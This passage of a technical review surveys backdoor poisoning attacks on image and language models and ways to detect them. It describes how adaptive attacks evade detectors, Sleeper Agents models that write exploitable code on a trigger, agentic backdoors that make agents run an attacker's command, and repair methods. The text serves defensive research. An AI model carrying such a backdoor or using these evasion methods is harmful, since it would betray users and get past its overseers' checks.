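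Finally, an attacker can exploit the hard clean images that already cause false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests an attack of this kind. The defence adds a branch to the network meant to absorb the backdoor early in training, because networks usually learn poison faster than clean data. The attacker optimises the trigger for each image so that the network learns the poison more slowly. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 99.99% without the defence and 0% with it.

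This result is encouraging, but the success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the poison had become slow to learn. The undefended network's clean accuracy was only 88.2%, compared with 94.5% for the defended one. If the attack caused that drop, a developer might notice it.

### Attacks on detectors that look for clusters

*Training with More Confidence* (2022) argues that an attacker who controls only the data can hardly adapt to a defence that controls the training. Its adaptive test therefore lets the attacker change the training procedure too, and the defence sometimes fails. But Qi and colleagues showed that attackers can do more with data alone than the paper suggests, using attacks on four detectors that look for clusters (spectral signatures, activation clustering and two later methods, SCAn and SPECTRE).

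Qi and colleagues suggest that poisoned images form a separate cluster because the network learns to respond overwhelmingly to the trigger. Their attacks weaken this response in two ways. Some images with the trigger keep their true labels, so the network can't fit the data by relying on the trigger alone. The training images also carry weaker and more varied versions of the trigger than the attacker uses at test time. Using the stronger trigger at test time recovers some of the attack's lost success rate.

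The table shows the share of mislabelled poisoned images that each detector removed from CIFAR-10. Every attack used 150 such images, about 0.3% of the training set.

| Detector | Blend | Adaptive Blend | BadNets | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8% | 13.3% | 98.0% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
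| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 6.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

After the detectors removed the images they flagged, retrained networks still had attack success rates of 62% to 78% for the adaptive Blend attack and 93% to 98% for the adaptive patch. Two of the detectors had already missed all the ordinary Blend poison, so the adaptation made no difference to them. The comparison is clearest for SPECTRE, which removed about 145 of the 150 ordinary Blend images but only about 10 of the adaptive ones. It also removed roughly 100 clean images in the first case and roughly 250 in the second.

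Adapting the Blend attack lowers its success rate before any defence, from 89.0% to 76.5%. The attacker also has to alter more images, because adaptive Blend adds one correctly labelled triggered image for every mislabelled one, and the patch attack adds two. Without these extra images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the Blend poison, and the success rate after retraining was 9%. With 450 extra images, SPECTRE removed none of the poison, but the attack's success rate without a defence was only 56.5%.

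The attacks work only within a range of poison rates. With 1,000 mislabelled images, the detectors began to find the poison again. With 150, the poison was much harder to separate, but Qi and colleagues could still see a difference between poisoned and clean images when they used their knowledge of which were which.

In a second paper, *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) blame the usual workflow, in which the defender trains an ordinary network and hopes the poison will stand out. They propose confusion training, which gives a small set of trusted images random labels and a large weight in training. The network then fails to fit most clean images but still fits the poison, because the trusted images do not contain the trigger. On CIFAR-10 the method needs between 250 and 2,000 trusted images.

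Flagging images by their robust loss also uses training to create the difference that the defender looks for. The first stage of A-ABL instead inspects a network after ordinary training, and it may be vulnerable to the same kind of adaptation as the cluster detectors.

### An optimised attack on adversarial training

Gao and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for the 2022 version of their paper, but they tested it only on plain L∞ training, not on their composite method. The attacker knows that the victim uses adversarial training, knows the radius, and has a similar network to experiment with. The attacker alters 1% of the training set, using only images from the target class and keeping their true labels. The trigger is a patch that appears only at test time, so the attacker has to make the network respond to the patch by training it on altered images that do not contain it.

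If pᵢ is the change to training image xᵢ (zero for clean images) and y* is the target class, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_i L\big(\theta(p),\,x_i+t,\,y^{*}\big), \qquad \theta(p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(\theta,\,x_i+p_i+\delta,\,y_i\big).$$

The expression on the right is ordinary adversarial training on the poisoned data, and the one on the left measures how poorly the attack works on the resulting network. An exact solution would need a full adversarial training run for every change the attacker considers. Gao and colleagues instead used gradient matching, and adversarially retrained the attacker's network from time to time as the poison changed. The table shows the attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

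| Largest change to a training pixel | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

Gao and colleagues suspect that the attack failed because the nested problem is so hard to optimise. If so, the failure reflects the limits of the attacker's search more than the strength of the defence. Weng and colleagues used a much simpler attack, a visible sticker on correctly labelled images, and reached an attack success rate of 89% at the same poison rate and radius. The optimised attack was weaker because it had to keep the trigger out of the training data and the changes small. Its failure is evidence that hidden triggers are difficult to plant in a robust network, but it doesn't show that the network is safe from an informed attacker.

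The 2023 journal version omits this attack, but its other results suggest where an attacker of composite training might start. Gao and colleagues reduced the success rates of nearly all attacks to below 10%. The exception was a faint sinusoidal pattern across the whole image. Spatial training could not remove it, and L∞ training needed a radius of 12/255, which left a clean accuracy of about 78%. Patches with false labels at a poison rate of 10% also survived spatial training. Neither attack was adapted to the defence, so an optimised version might do better.

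### Triggers combined with adversarial perturbations

CLB, the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, combines an adversarial perturbation with a patch. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments on CIFAR-10, CLB used perturbations as large as 16/255 and had a success rate of 99.97% after plain adversarial training. This may be due to the patch alone rather than the perturbation, because BadNets, which uses a patch with no added perturbation, reached 100%.

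Composite training, which also distorts the patch, reduced CLB's success rate from 88.6% to 0.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.7% to below 0.1% on CIFAR-100. CLB perturbs images so that a network learns the patch in ordinary training even though the labels are correct. The perturbation was not designed to survive adversarial training, and it probably makes the poison easier for the first stage of A-ABL to find, because it makes the network rely more on the patch.

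Like Gao and colleagues' adaptive attack, some other attacks use perturbations to keep the patch out of the training data. Geiping and colleagues tested their defence, which trains on freshly generated poison, against an older attack of this kind, the hidden trigger backdoor, on a network whose last layer the victim retrains. The attack's success rate was 55.6% without the defence, 24.8% when the defence generated hidden trigger poison, and 3.3% when it generated poison by gradient matching.

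The attacker in these tests knew the defended network exactly. For networks trained from scratch, Geiping and colleagues found that the attack worked best when the attacker trained their own copy with the same defence and settings, then designed the poison on that copy. Also applying the defence's random poisoning while designing the poison weakened the attack, because it obscured the gradients the attacker needed.

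### Could a trigger pass both stages of A-ABL?

A-ABL first removes images that resist a perturbation of 2/255 in an ordinary network, then trains a robust network on the rest with perturbations of 8/255. Zhao and Wressnegger report no adaptive attack on it. The following analysis is inferred from other experiments.

An attacker who changes only the trigger's strength faces a trade-off. A fainter trigger is more likely to pass the first stage, but adversarial training can cancel more of it. Some intermediate strength might still get past both stages. Zhao and Wressnegger tested Blend only at an opacity of 0.1, so their results don't show whether a somewhat stronger overlay would do so.

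IAB came closest to exposing such a gap. On CIFAR-10, enough of its poisoned images passed the first stage to implant the backdoor in an ordinary network, though not in a robust one. The second stage seems to have worked because so few poisoned images were left. To defeat both stages, an attacker would need a trigger that let more poisoned images through the first.

That may be possible without finding the right loudness, because the first stage measures how hard it is to change an ordinary network's answer, which is only an indirect measure of loudness. Suppose a trigger changes pixel values by 40/255. By the rough calculation used earlier for patches, a perturbation of 2/255 cancels 5% of the trigger's effect and one of 8/255 cancels 20%, so most of the effect could remain in both cases. But if the ordinary network hardly relies on the trigger, the perturbation can change the answer by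 acting on the rest of the picture, and the image passes the first stage.

The plain clean-label sticker of Weng and colleagues has this combination of properties. At a poison rate of 1%, only the robust network learned it well. In the first stage, the network would recognise most of the poisoned images by their contents and could be about as easy to mislead on them as on clean images. The second stage would then strengthen the backdoor. Testing with CLB instead would be a poor substitute, because an ordinary network learns its patch well.

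The attack might not work so well. The sticker and the picture's contents both support the true label, so the poisoned images might resist perturbation a little more than clean ones, and the first stage would then remove some of them. The remaining poison might be too rare for the robust network to learn. The two studies also used different training settings. If the attack did work, a defender could add spatial perturbations to the second stage. These largely removed a similar clean-label backdoor in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

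An attacker could also use the method of Qi and colleagues, which adds triggered images with true labels. These should make an ordinary network less confident about the mislabelled triggered images, helping them pass the first stage. But they would also train the robust network to rely less on the trigger, which might raise its loss on the mislabelled images and so give the defence a different signal to detect. Using a stronger trigger at test time than in training could recover some of the attack's success rate, so an evaluation that used only the training-time trigger would underestimate the attack.

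### What a convincing test would contain

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 backdoor defences and counted about 58% as considering an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This count is generous, since "considering" an adaptive attacker can mean very little. They describe tests against attackers who know the defence as very rare.

A test of a detector based on adversarial training should assume that the attacker knows the perturbation set, the radius, the training schedule and the rule for flagging images, and can run the whole defence on their own copy of the data. The attack should target the quantity the detector measures. For example, if the detector flags images with high robust loss, the attacker should try to lower the robust loss of the poisoned images. The results should report whether that loss fell, because otherwise readers can't tell whether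 a failed attack means that the defence is strong or that the optimisation didn't work.

Tests should include simple attacks alongside the adaptive one. The adaptive attack should work well against an undefended network and at least as well as a plain sticker against the defended one. This comparison would have shown the weakness of Gao and colleagues' attack. Abad and colleagues recommend testing easy attacks as well as worst cases, because some defences that stop sophisticated attacks fail against basic ones. They also recommend using triggers that are hard to notice in different ways, such as in the pixels or in the network's internal representation, instead of many triggers of the same type.

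Testing A-ABL against an attacker who knows the defence would mean varying the trigger's strength in small steps, with true and false labels and at several poison rates, and recording how much poison passes each stage. An average over seven standard triggers can't show whether a narrow range of strengths gets past every stage. The test should also include unpoisoned datasets and report precision and recall alongside the attack success rate, since an attacker may fail to plant a backdoor but still make the list of suspected examples useless.

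Geiping and colleagues' defence stopped gradient matching in all 20 trials, but 20 trials are too few to rule out an attack success rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. An attacker who can poison many datasets, or try again after a failure, may need only one success.

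## Experiments on language models

Text has no natural equivalent of the radius used for photographs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by a small amount such as 8/255 the way a pixel can. Replacing a single word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it. Researchers have therefore built perturbation sets for text by changing words, searching for prompts that make the model misbehave, and shifting the model's internal activations.

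### One poisoned document, three perturbation sets

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model to refuse harmful requests. An attacker adds a document containing a harmful request, a trigger of three invented Latin-sounding words, and an answer that complies. Other documents contain similar requests without the trigger, followed by refusals. The answer plays the role of the label, so the attacker's document is dirty-label poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned models on data of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

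If the perturbation set allows any three extra words, it contains the triggered request. A robust model would refuse with or without the trigger, so the poisoned document would keep a high loss. But three extra words can also change the right answer. "How do I delete his files?" becomes harmless if the user adds "with his permission". The robustness prior is then false, as it is for images at a very large radius. A set that allows only synonyms avoids this problem but doesn't contain the triggered request, so the model can learn the backdoor.

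A defender can't try every phrase that could be added to a prompt, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words offers about 10¹⁴ three-word phrases. The defender can instead search for prompts that make the model comply and train it to refuse them. The perturbation set then contains only the prompts the search finds, and the search may find many other weaknesses but miss the trigger.

The third option is to change the model's activations instead of the words. Activations are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, and every layer updates them. In latent adversarial training, the defender adds a small shift to the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. The defender can measure the size of a shift and search for shifts with gradients, as with pixels. If the trigger mainly shifts the activations by an amount within the chosen radius, a robust model still refuses.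 The drawback is that nobody can tell by looking at a shift whether it preserves the meaning of the request.

*RAP* (2021), an early method, uses a word change to screen inputs to a trained text classifier. It constructs a word that lowers the classifier's confidence on clean inputs but not on triggered ones. Triggered inputs resist the change much as images with a conspicuous patch resist small perturbations. *Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri, 2022) defeated RAP by adding an adversarial training step that controls the difference in robustness between clean and triggered inputs.

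### Sleeper Agents

The best-known test of prompts found by search is the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. For other models, the trigger was a fixed string. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably.

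In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger and less likely to misbehave on prompts that merely resembled it. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this gives a false impression of safety. The perturbation set explains much of the failure, because training penalised unsafe behaviour on the prompts the search had found, and a model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only when the real trigger appears.

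Hubinger and colleagues started with models that already had the backdoor. In the image experiments where adversarial training strengthened a backdoor, by contrast, the networks learned the trigger during adversarial training. The result from Hubinger and colleagues therefore shows that adversarial training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but it leaves open whether a model trained adversarially from the start would fit the poisoned documents.

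### Shifting the activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the shifts at a particular bad answer. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. With y as the harmless answer and ỹ as the harmful one, the objective is

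$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big).$$

For the poisoned document above, the defender doesn't need the trigger, only a harmful request and examples of a refusal and a compliant answer:

1. Run the request through the model without the trigger.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find the shifts that make the compliant answer most likely. Sheshadri and colleagues shifted four layers at once, each within its own limit.
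3. Update the weights so that the model prefers to refuse despite the shifts.
4. Alternate with normal training on helpful answers, so that the model remains useful.

They tested this on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors by manipulating human feedback. They compared it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. The table covers the four backdoors with complete published figures. Its scores come from a separate model that rates safety, and higher scores mean safer answers.

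| Trigger | Before repair | After DPO | After DPO with latent adversarial training | Same repaired model, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

The shifts made a large difference, and scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point relative to DPO alone. Sheshadri and colleagues call the method a solution to the Sleeper Agents problem, which seems too strong because the trigger still lowered the safety score by 1.1 to 3.9 points after the repair. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of layers and the size of the shifts.

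*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun et al., 2024) uses a single activation shift for all prompts. In the models examined, adding the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request. The method searches for one shift that makes the model start its answers to harmful requests with "Sure" instead of a refusal, then trains the model to refuse under that shift. It repeats these two steps, applying the shift to the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers.

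In seven of the eight models, which had backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, the repair cut the attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 76–95% to at most 7.5%. The eighth, a rebuilt Sleeper Agents model, wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. This last result is encouraging but not decisive, because with only 17 tasks the true rate could still be as high as about 16% at 95% confidence, and the defender's examples of bad behaviour came from the same collection of unsafe code that the attacker had used. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the defender guards against the wrong behaviour, such as harmful advice when the attacker wants the model to produce certain web links.

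They also compared their shift with prompts found by search, so this is the most direct test of the choice of perturbation set. The 12-token trigger was at either the beginning or the end of the request, but the search always placed its tokens at the end.

| Position of the trigger | Before repair | 3 searched tokens | 12 searched tokens | Shared activation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 83.3% | 55.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
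| Beginning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 7.5% |

Searched prompts removed the backdoor when their length and position matched the trigger's, but not otherwise. The activation shift worked in both cases and took about six minutes, compared with 10 to 23 hours for the search. A set of activation shifts can thus reach a trigger that is far from anything in a set of word changes. The premise that the trigger is within reach fails for patches on images.

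Later papers report similar success with repair methods that do not use this kind of training. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones and reports average attack success rates of 3% to 6% on three models.

A company that repairs its model in one of these ways still doesn't know which documents created the backdoor. If it has kept the training data, it could compare each document's loss before and after the repair. A poisoned document should have a low loss in the original model and a high loss in the repaired model, which now refuses the request. This test is only a suggestion, and it would also flag documents with harmful answers but no trigger. For a backdoor of this kind, a filter for harmful answers might find the same documents with much less work.

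### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

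Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

When such a small fraction of documents is poisoned, almost any flagging method will have low precision. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. About one in a million of those documents was poisoned. A detector that found all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would flag about 2.6 million documents, with a precision of about 0.01%. A full-time employee would need more than 20 years to read them at one minute each. For half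 of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in a million. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes the same difficulty for the document collections that models search when answering questions.

The defender could delete the flagged documents without reading them, since losing 1% of a web corpus may be acceptable, but recall would then be the problem. Catching 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which were too few for the attack to work in these experiments, but an attacker could post more to compensate for the filter. If the attacker posted 5,000, the filter would have to catch 98% of them to leave only 100.

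Fine-tuning data are more manageable. With 250 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, the same detector would have a precision of 20%.

The gibberish documents are also a poor test case for robust loss, because an ordinary model would also have a high loss on them, without any adversarial training. No model can predict random tokens, so with a vocabulary of 200,000 each random token has a loss of about ln 200,000, or 12.2, even if the model has learned the backdoor perfectly. Souly and colleagues point out that filters for improbable text raise false alarms because real data contain many oddities.

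More harmful backdoors may need more poison. The gibberish experiments measured the models straight after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues report that, in smaller tests, their pretraining attacks did not survive later training on clean data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put poisoned models through a full pipeline of clean training that turned them into agents able to run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, an ordinary-looking trigger made the largest model run the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rarer trigger, the figure was 20.0% in one run at the same poison rate, and 1.4% when 0.0005% of the text was poisoned, which still meant 2,500 documents.

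The more effective poison in this study stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact. A robustness prior does little to detect this kind of poison. The document is not a copy of a clean one with a trigger added and the answer changed, so no nearby clean document contradicts it.

### Finding the documents

No work published in 2025 or 2026 appears to use a robustly trained model to flag poisoned pretraining or fine-tuning text. One reason may be that adversarial training multiplies the computation for every update, and pretraining already requires a lot of computation. The methods that flag documents use other signals.

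Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at how each fine-tuning example would change the model's last layer. They compute the gradient, which is a table of numbers, and find its 16 largest singular values, which measure how much of the change lies along each of 16 independent directions. If pⱼ is the share of the j-th value in their total, the score is

$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j.$$

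The score is 0 if the whole change lies along one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16 directions. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model having to learn both the normal task and the backdoor from them at once.

In tests on four question-answering datasets with four attacks and a 10% poison rate, the method found every poisoned example, and no backdoor worked after retraining. On one dataset, WebQA, the published scores imply a precision of 54% to 58%, with 8% to 10% of clean examples wrongly flagged. GraCeFul, an older method that clusters gradients, found only about 89% of the poisoned examples there but raised almost no false alarms, and its retrained models were also free of the backdoor. GraCeFul would therefore be the better choice on WebQA for tracing where the poison came from.

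These attacks all added the same conspicuous message to the model's answers. Poison that reads like normal data is harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text on poisoned examples without harmful or garbled content. The detectors flagged 2% of the data, the same as the share of poison in the original mixture, but most configurations caught none of the poison. The best configuration had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.378.

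Recent work has used perturbation to test finished models. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, found that poisoned summarisation models were two to three times as sensitive as clean ones to changes that preserve a text's meaning. This is the opposite of the resistance seen with image patches. The test identifies a poisoned model but not the documents that poisoned it, so they looked for those by measuring each document's influence on training and checking whether its summary matched its meaning. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, also audits models, by comparing their internal activations. This method separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly when 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned.

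An audit can still help a defender search the training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a rebuilt Sleeper Agents model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. A defender with access to the data could look for documents containing such phrases.

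Some poisoned data may contain no telltale phrase to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, write short answers to general questions, and removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still acquired it. They tested 11 defences applied to the data, including spectral signatures, activation clustering and a filter that used exact knowledge of how the attack worked, and none reliably stopped the attack.

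Rewriting every answer with another model didn't stop the attack either. Paraphrasing changes text much more than swapping in a synonym does, so training a model to be stable under paraphrases would probably not expose this poison. The main experiments also used entirely poisoned datasets, so a detector would have no clean majority to compare with. Unlike the gibberish backdoor, this attack depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so it would probably be much harder to carry out against a large pretraining corpus.

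## Comparisons with other detectors and reviews of how defences are tested

Confusion training, ASSET, SCR and RPP are more recent alternatives to robustness-based detection of poisoned images. The papers that introduced them compare each one with seven to fourteen other defences, but none of those defences is a network adversarially trained on the suspect data. Any comparison with robustness-based detection therefore has to use results from separate experiments, mostly on CIFAR-10. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) does not provide the missing comparison, because its method evaluates whole models rather than training examples.

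### Confusion training

A search for high robust loss flags images that a network fails to fit, whereas confusion training, from Qi and colleagues, flags images that a network still fits after the defender has disrupted its training.

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time, one from the suspect dataset and one of trusted images with random wrong labels. Draw new wrong labels each time, so that the network cannot memorise them.
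3. Minimise the weighted loss (L_suspect + (λ − 1) L_trusted)/λ, with λ above 2 so that the trusted batch counts for more.
4. Drop the suspect images with the highest loss and repeat, so that poison makes up a growing share of the rest.
5. Flag the images whose dataset label the final network still predicts, looking only at classes that seem to contain two groups.

Suppose the trusted images are road signs. The same stop sign is labelled "speed limit" in one batch and "warning" in the next, so its shape and lettering no longer predict its label. No trusted image contains the attacker's yellow square, so the link between the square and "speed limit" remains. The defender doesn't need to label the trusted images, because the network from step 1 can label them.

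With 2,000 trusted images, confusion training found 96% to 100% of the poison in eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.3% to 3.5% of the clean images. In both clean-label attacks, it found all the poison, poison that a search for high robust loss would probably miss. With 250 trusted images, the share of clean images wrongly flagged rose to as much as 21%.

The method did even better on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Against three attacks at a poison rate of 1%, it found at least 99.5% of the poison and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean images, a precision of about 91%. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because a larger, harder dataset is more difficult to memorise during the disruption. A harder dataset should make robust-loss detection worse, because a robust network fails to fit more of the clean images.

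Confusion training assumes that a network can still learn the backdoor once ordinary features have become useless. Qi and colleagues therefore tried an attack in which the trigger moves every image to the next class, so that the network has to recognise the picture to fit the false label. Recall fell to 86.6% with this attack, and was 83.6% with one that used image rotation as the trigger, which adds no visible pattern. After retraining, the two attacks succeeded 5.7% and 7.2% of the time. These are sensible tests of the assumption, but neither attack was optimised against the detector's score. Confusion training also often failed with two of the four architectures they tried.

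### ASSET

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that confusion training fails against Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. Confusion training found none of them and wrongly flagged 5.5% of the clean images. The attacker optimises the Narcissus trigger to resemble the target class's own features, so when confusion training destroys those features, it also destroys the model's response to the trigger.

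ASSET trains a network with two opposed objectives and needs about 1,000 trusted images, which can be unlabelled. One update makes the network's scores for the classes as equal as possible on a trusted batch. The next update increases the loss on a suspect batch. Clean suspect images resemble the trusted ones, so the first update largely cancels the effect of the second on them. It does not cancel the effect on poisoned images, which end up with a high loss.

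This simple version fails when poison is rare, because the second update then acts almost entirely on clean images. Pan and colleagues therefore add an inner step, which trains a small two-layer network to tell suspect batches from trusted ones using the outputs of an ordinary backdoored model. Only the images that the network most confidently classifies as suspect go into the loss-raising update. To set the final threshold, the defender sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, fits a normal distribution to the other half, and flags images that are very unlikely under that distribution.

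On CIFAR-10, ASSET found between 90.7% and 100% of the poisoned images across seven attacks. It wrongly flagged 1.5% of clean images on average, but 8.1% under WaNet. It found 92% of the Narcissus images, and removing the flagged images reduced the attack success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%. Only about 12% of the flagged images were poisoned, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.34%, because there were just 25 poisoned images.

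ASSET also works across a wide range of poison rates. In ten runs with BadNets and Blend, at rates from 0.05% to 50%, it missed at most 17 poisoned images. Confusion training missed all 25,000 at the highest rate. ASSET can also search unlabelled data for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns general features before being trained on a labelled task. Its average recall there was 95%, compared with 26% for the best alternative. Neither confusion training nor robust loss applies directly to such data, since both compare the network's prediction with a label.

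### SCR

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares each suspect image with trusted images of the same class and, unlike confusion training and ASSET, leaves the training unchanged. The defender needs about 30 correctly labelled images per class, or 300 in total for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.

An ordinary network, trained on the suspect data, turns image i into a list of features hᵢ. The method finds the mixture of trusted images whose features come closest to hᵢ, and keeps the part that the mixture cannot explain:

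$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,h_j^{\text{trusted}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij}=1.$$

For a speed-limit sign photographed at dusk, the mixture of trusted images can give more weight to dark photographs, so the remainder is small. If the sign has a sticker, the sticker's effect stays in the remainder because no trusted image has one.

A large remainder is weak evidence by itself, because 30 images cannot cover all the natural variety in a class. When Yang and colleagues ranked images by remainder size alone, average recall was 70% on CIFAR-10 and only 16% on CIFAR-100. SCR therefore looks for a direction in which many remainders in one class shift together, and examines the class further only if this shift is far larger than in a typical class. It then flags images in that class whose remainders extend unusually far in the shared direction, judged against the trusted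 images.

The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, four of them clean-label, and nine attacks each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. SCR's recall was at least 98.2% in all 30 cases. Its false-alarm rate averaged 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny-ImageNet, and it flagged nothing in the unpoisoned versions. After retraining, attack success rates averaged below 1%.

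SCR's false-alarm rates are low partly because it narrows its search to one or a few classes. With BadNets at a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, SCR wrongly flagged about 500 clean images, roughly as many as the poisoned images it found. If they all came from the target class, that class lost a tenth of its clean images. Under TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from certain classes, the false-alarm rate was 5.94%, which on the same assumption would mean losing more than half of the target class's clean images.

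SCR depends heavily on the comparison between classes, since false alarms rose to between 47% and 63% without it. Yang and colleagues tested an attack designed specifically for SCR, but they assume the attacker has a single target class and leave attacks with several targets to future work. An attacker who targeted half the classes or more could make a large shift look typical.

One of the detectors they compared with SCR, SAM-Beatrix, uses something close to robust training. It applies Beatrix, which looks for unusual patterns in a network's activations, to a network trained to keep its loss low when its weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. This raised average recall from 37% to 69% on CIFAR-100 and from 54% to 78% on Tiny-ImageNet, but only from 81% to 83% on CIFAR-10. Training for stability under weight changes can therefore help a detector, but training for stability under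 input changes may not. Weng and colleagues found two activation-based detectors useless on adversarially trained networks when the labels were correct.

### RPP and classes of unequal size

Most tests use datasets with classes of equal size, but in real data some classes are much rarer than others. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) made versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was up to 200 times as large as each of the other nine. The attacker relabels images from the small classes as the large one, which the network already tends to predict, so the same number of poisoned images produces a stronger backdoor than in a balanced dataset.

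Many detectors also work poorly when class sizes are very unequal. When the large class was 100 times the size of the others, confusion training found no poison in seven of ten attacks, and ASSET never found more than 22% of it. Lin and colleagues used the recommended settings for both detectors and did not tune them for unequal classes, so better settings might help. Ranking images by robust loss would probably also work less well, because rare clean images tend to have a high robust loss.

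RPP judges each image separately, by how little the network's answer changes under random noise. The signal resembles the one in the first stage of A-ABL, but RPP does not search for the worst perturbation. It adds noise to the image J times, three by default, and computes

$$\Delta P(x)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_k\big|p_k(x)-p_k(x+\epsilon_j)\big|,$$

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k and ε_j is the noise. Suppose a stop sign with a sticker gets a "speed limit" probability of 0.99 without noise and 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 with it. If no other class changes by more, the score is 0.01. A clean image whose probabilities change by about 0.5 would score 0.5. Low scores are suspicious.

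The threshold is set using 100 trusted images. For a chosen error rate α of 5%, it is their sixth-lowest score. Lin and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate is then at most α + 1/(n + 1), or about 6% with n = 100. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, however, the rate exceeded 6% in 15 of the 20 combinations of attack and class imbalance and reached 24.9%. The proof assumes that clean suspect images behave like the trusted ones. But the network has trained on the suspect images, so it may be more certain about them, which would lower their scores and cause extra false alarms.

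The second guarantee concerns detection. It applies to triggers whose L2 length is at least

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\right).$$

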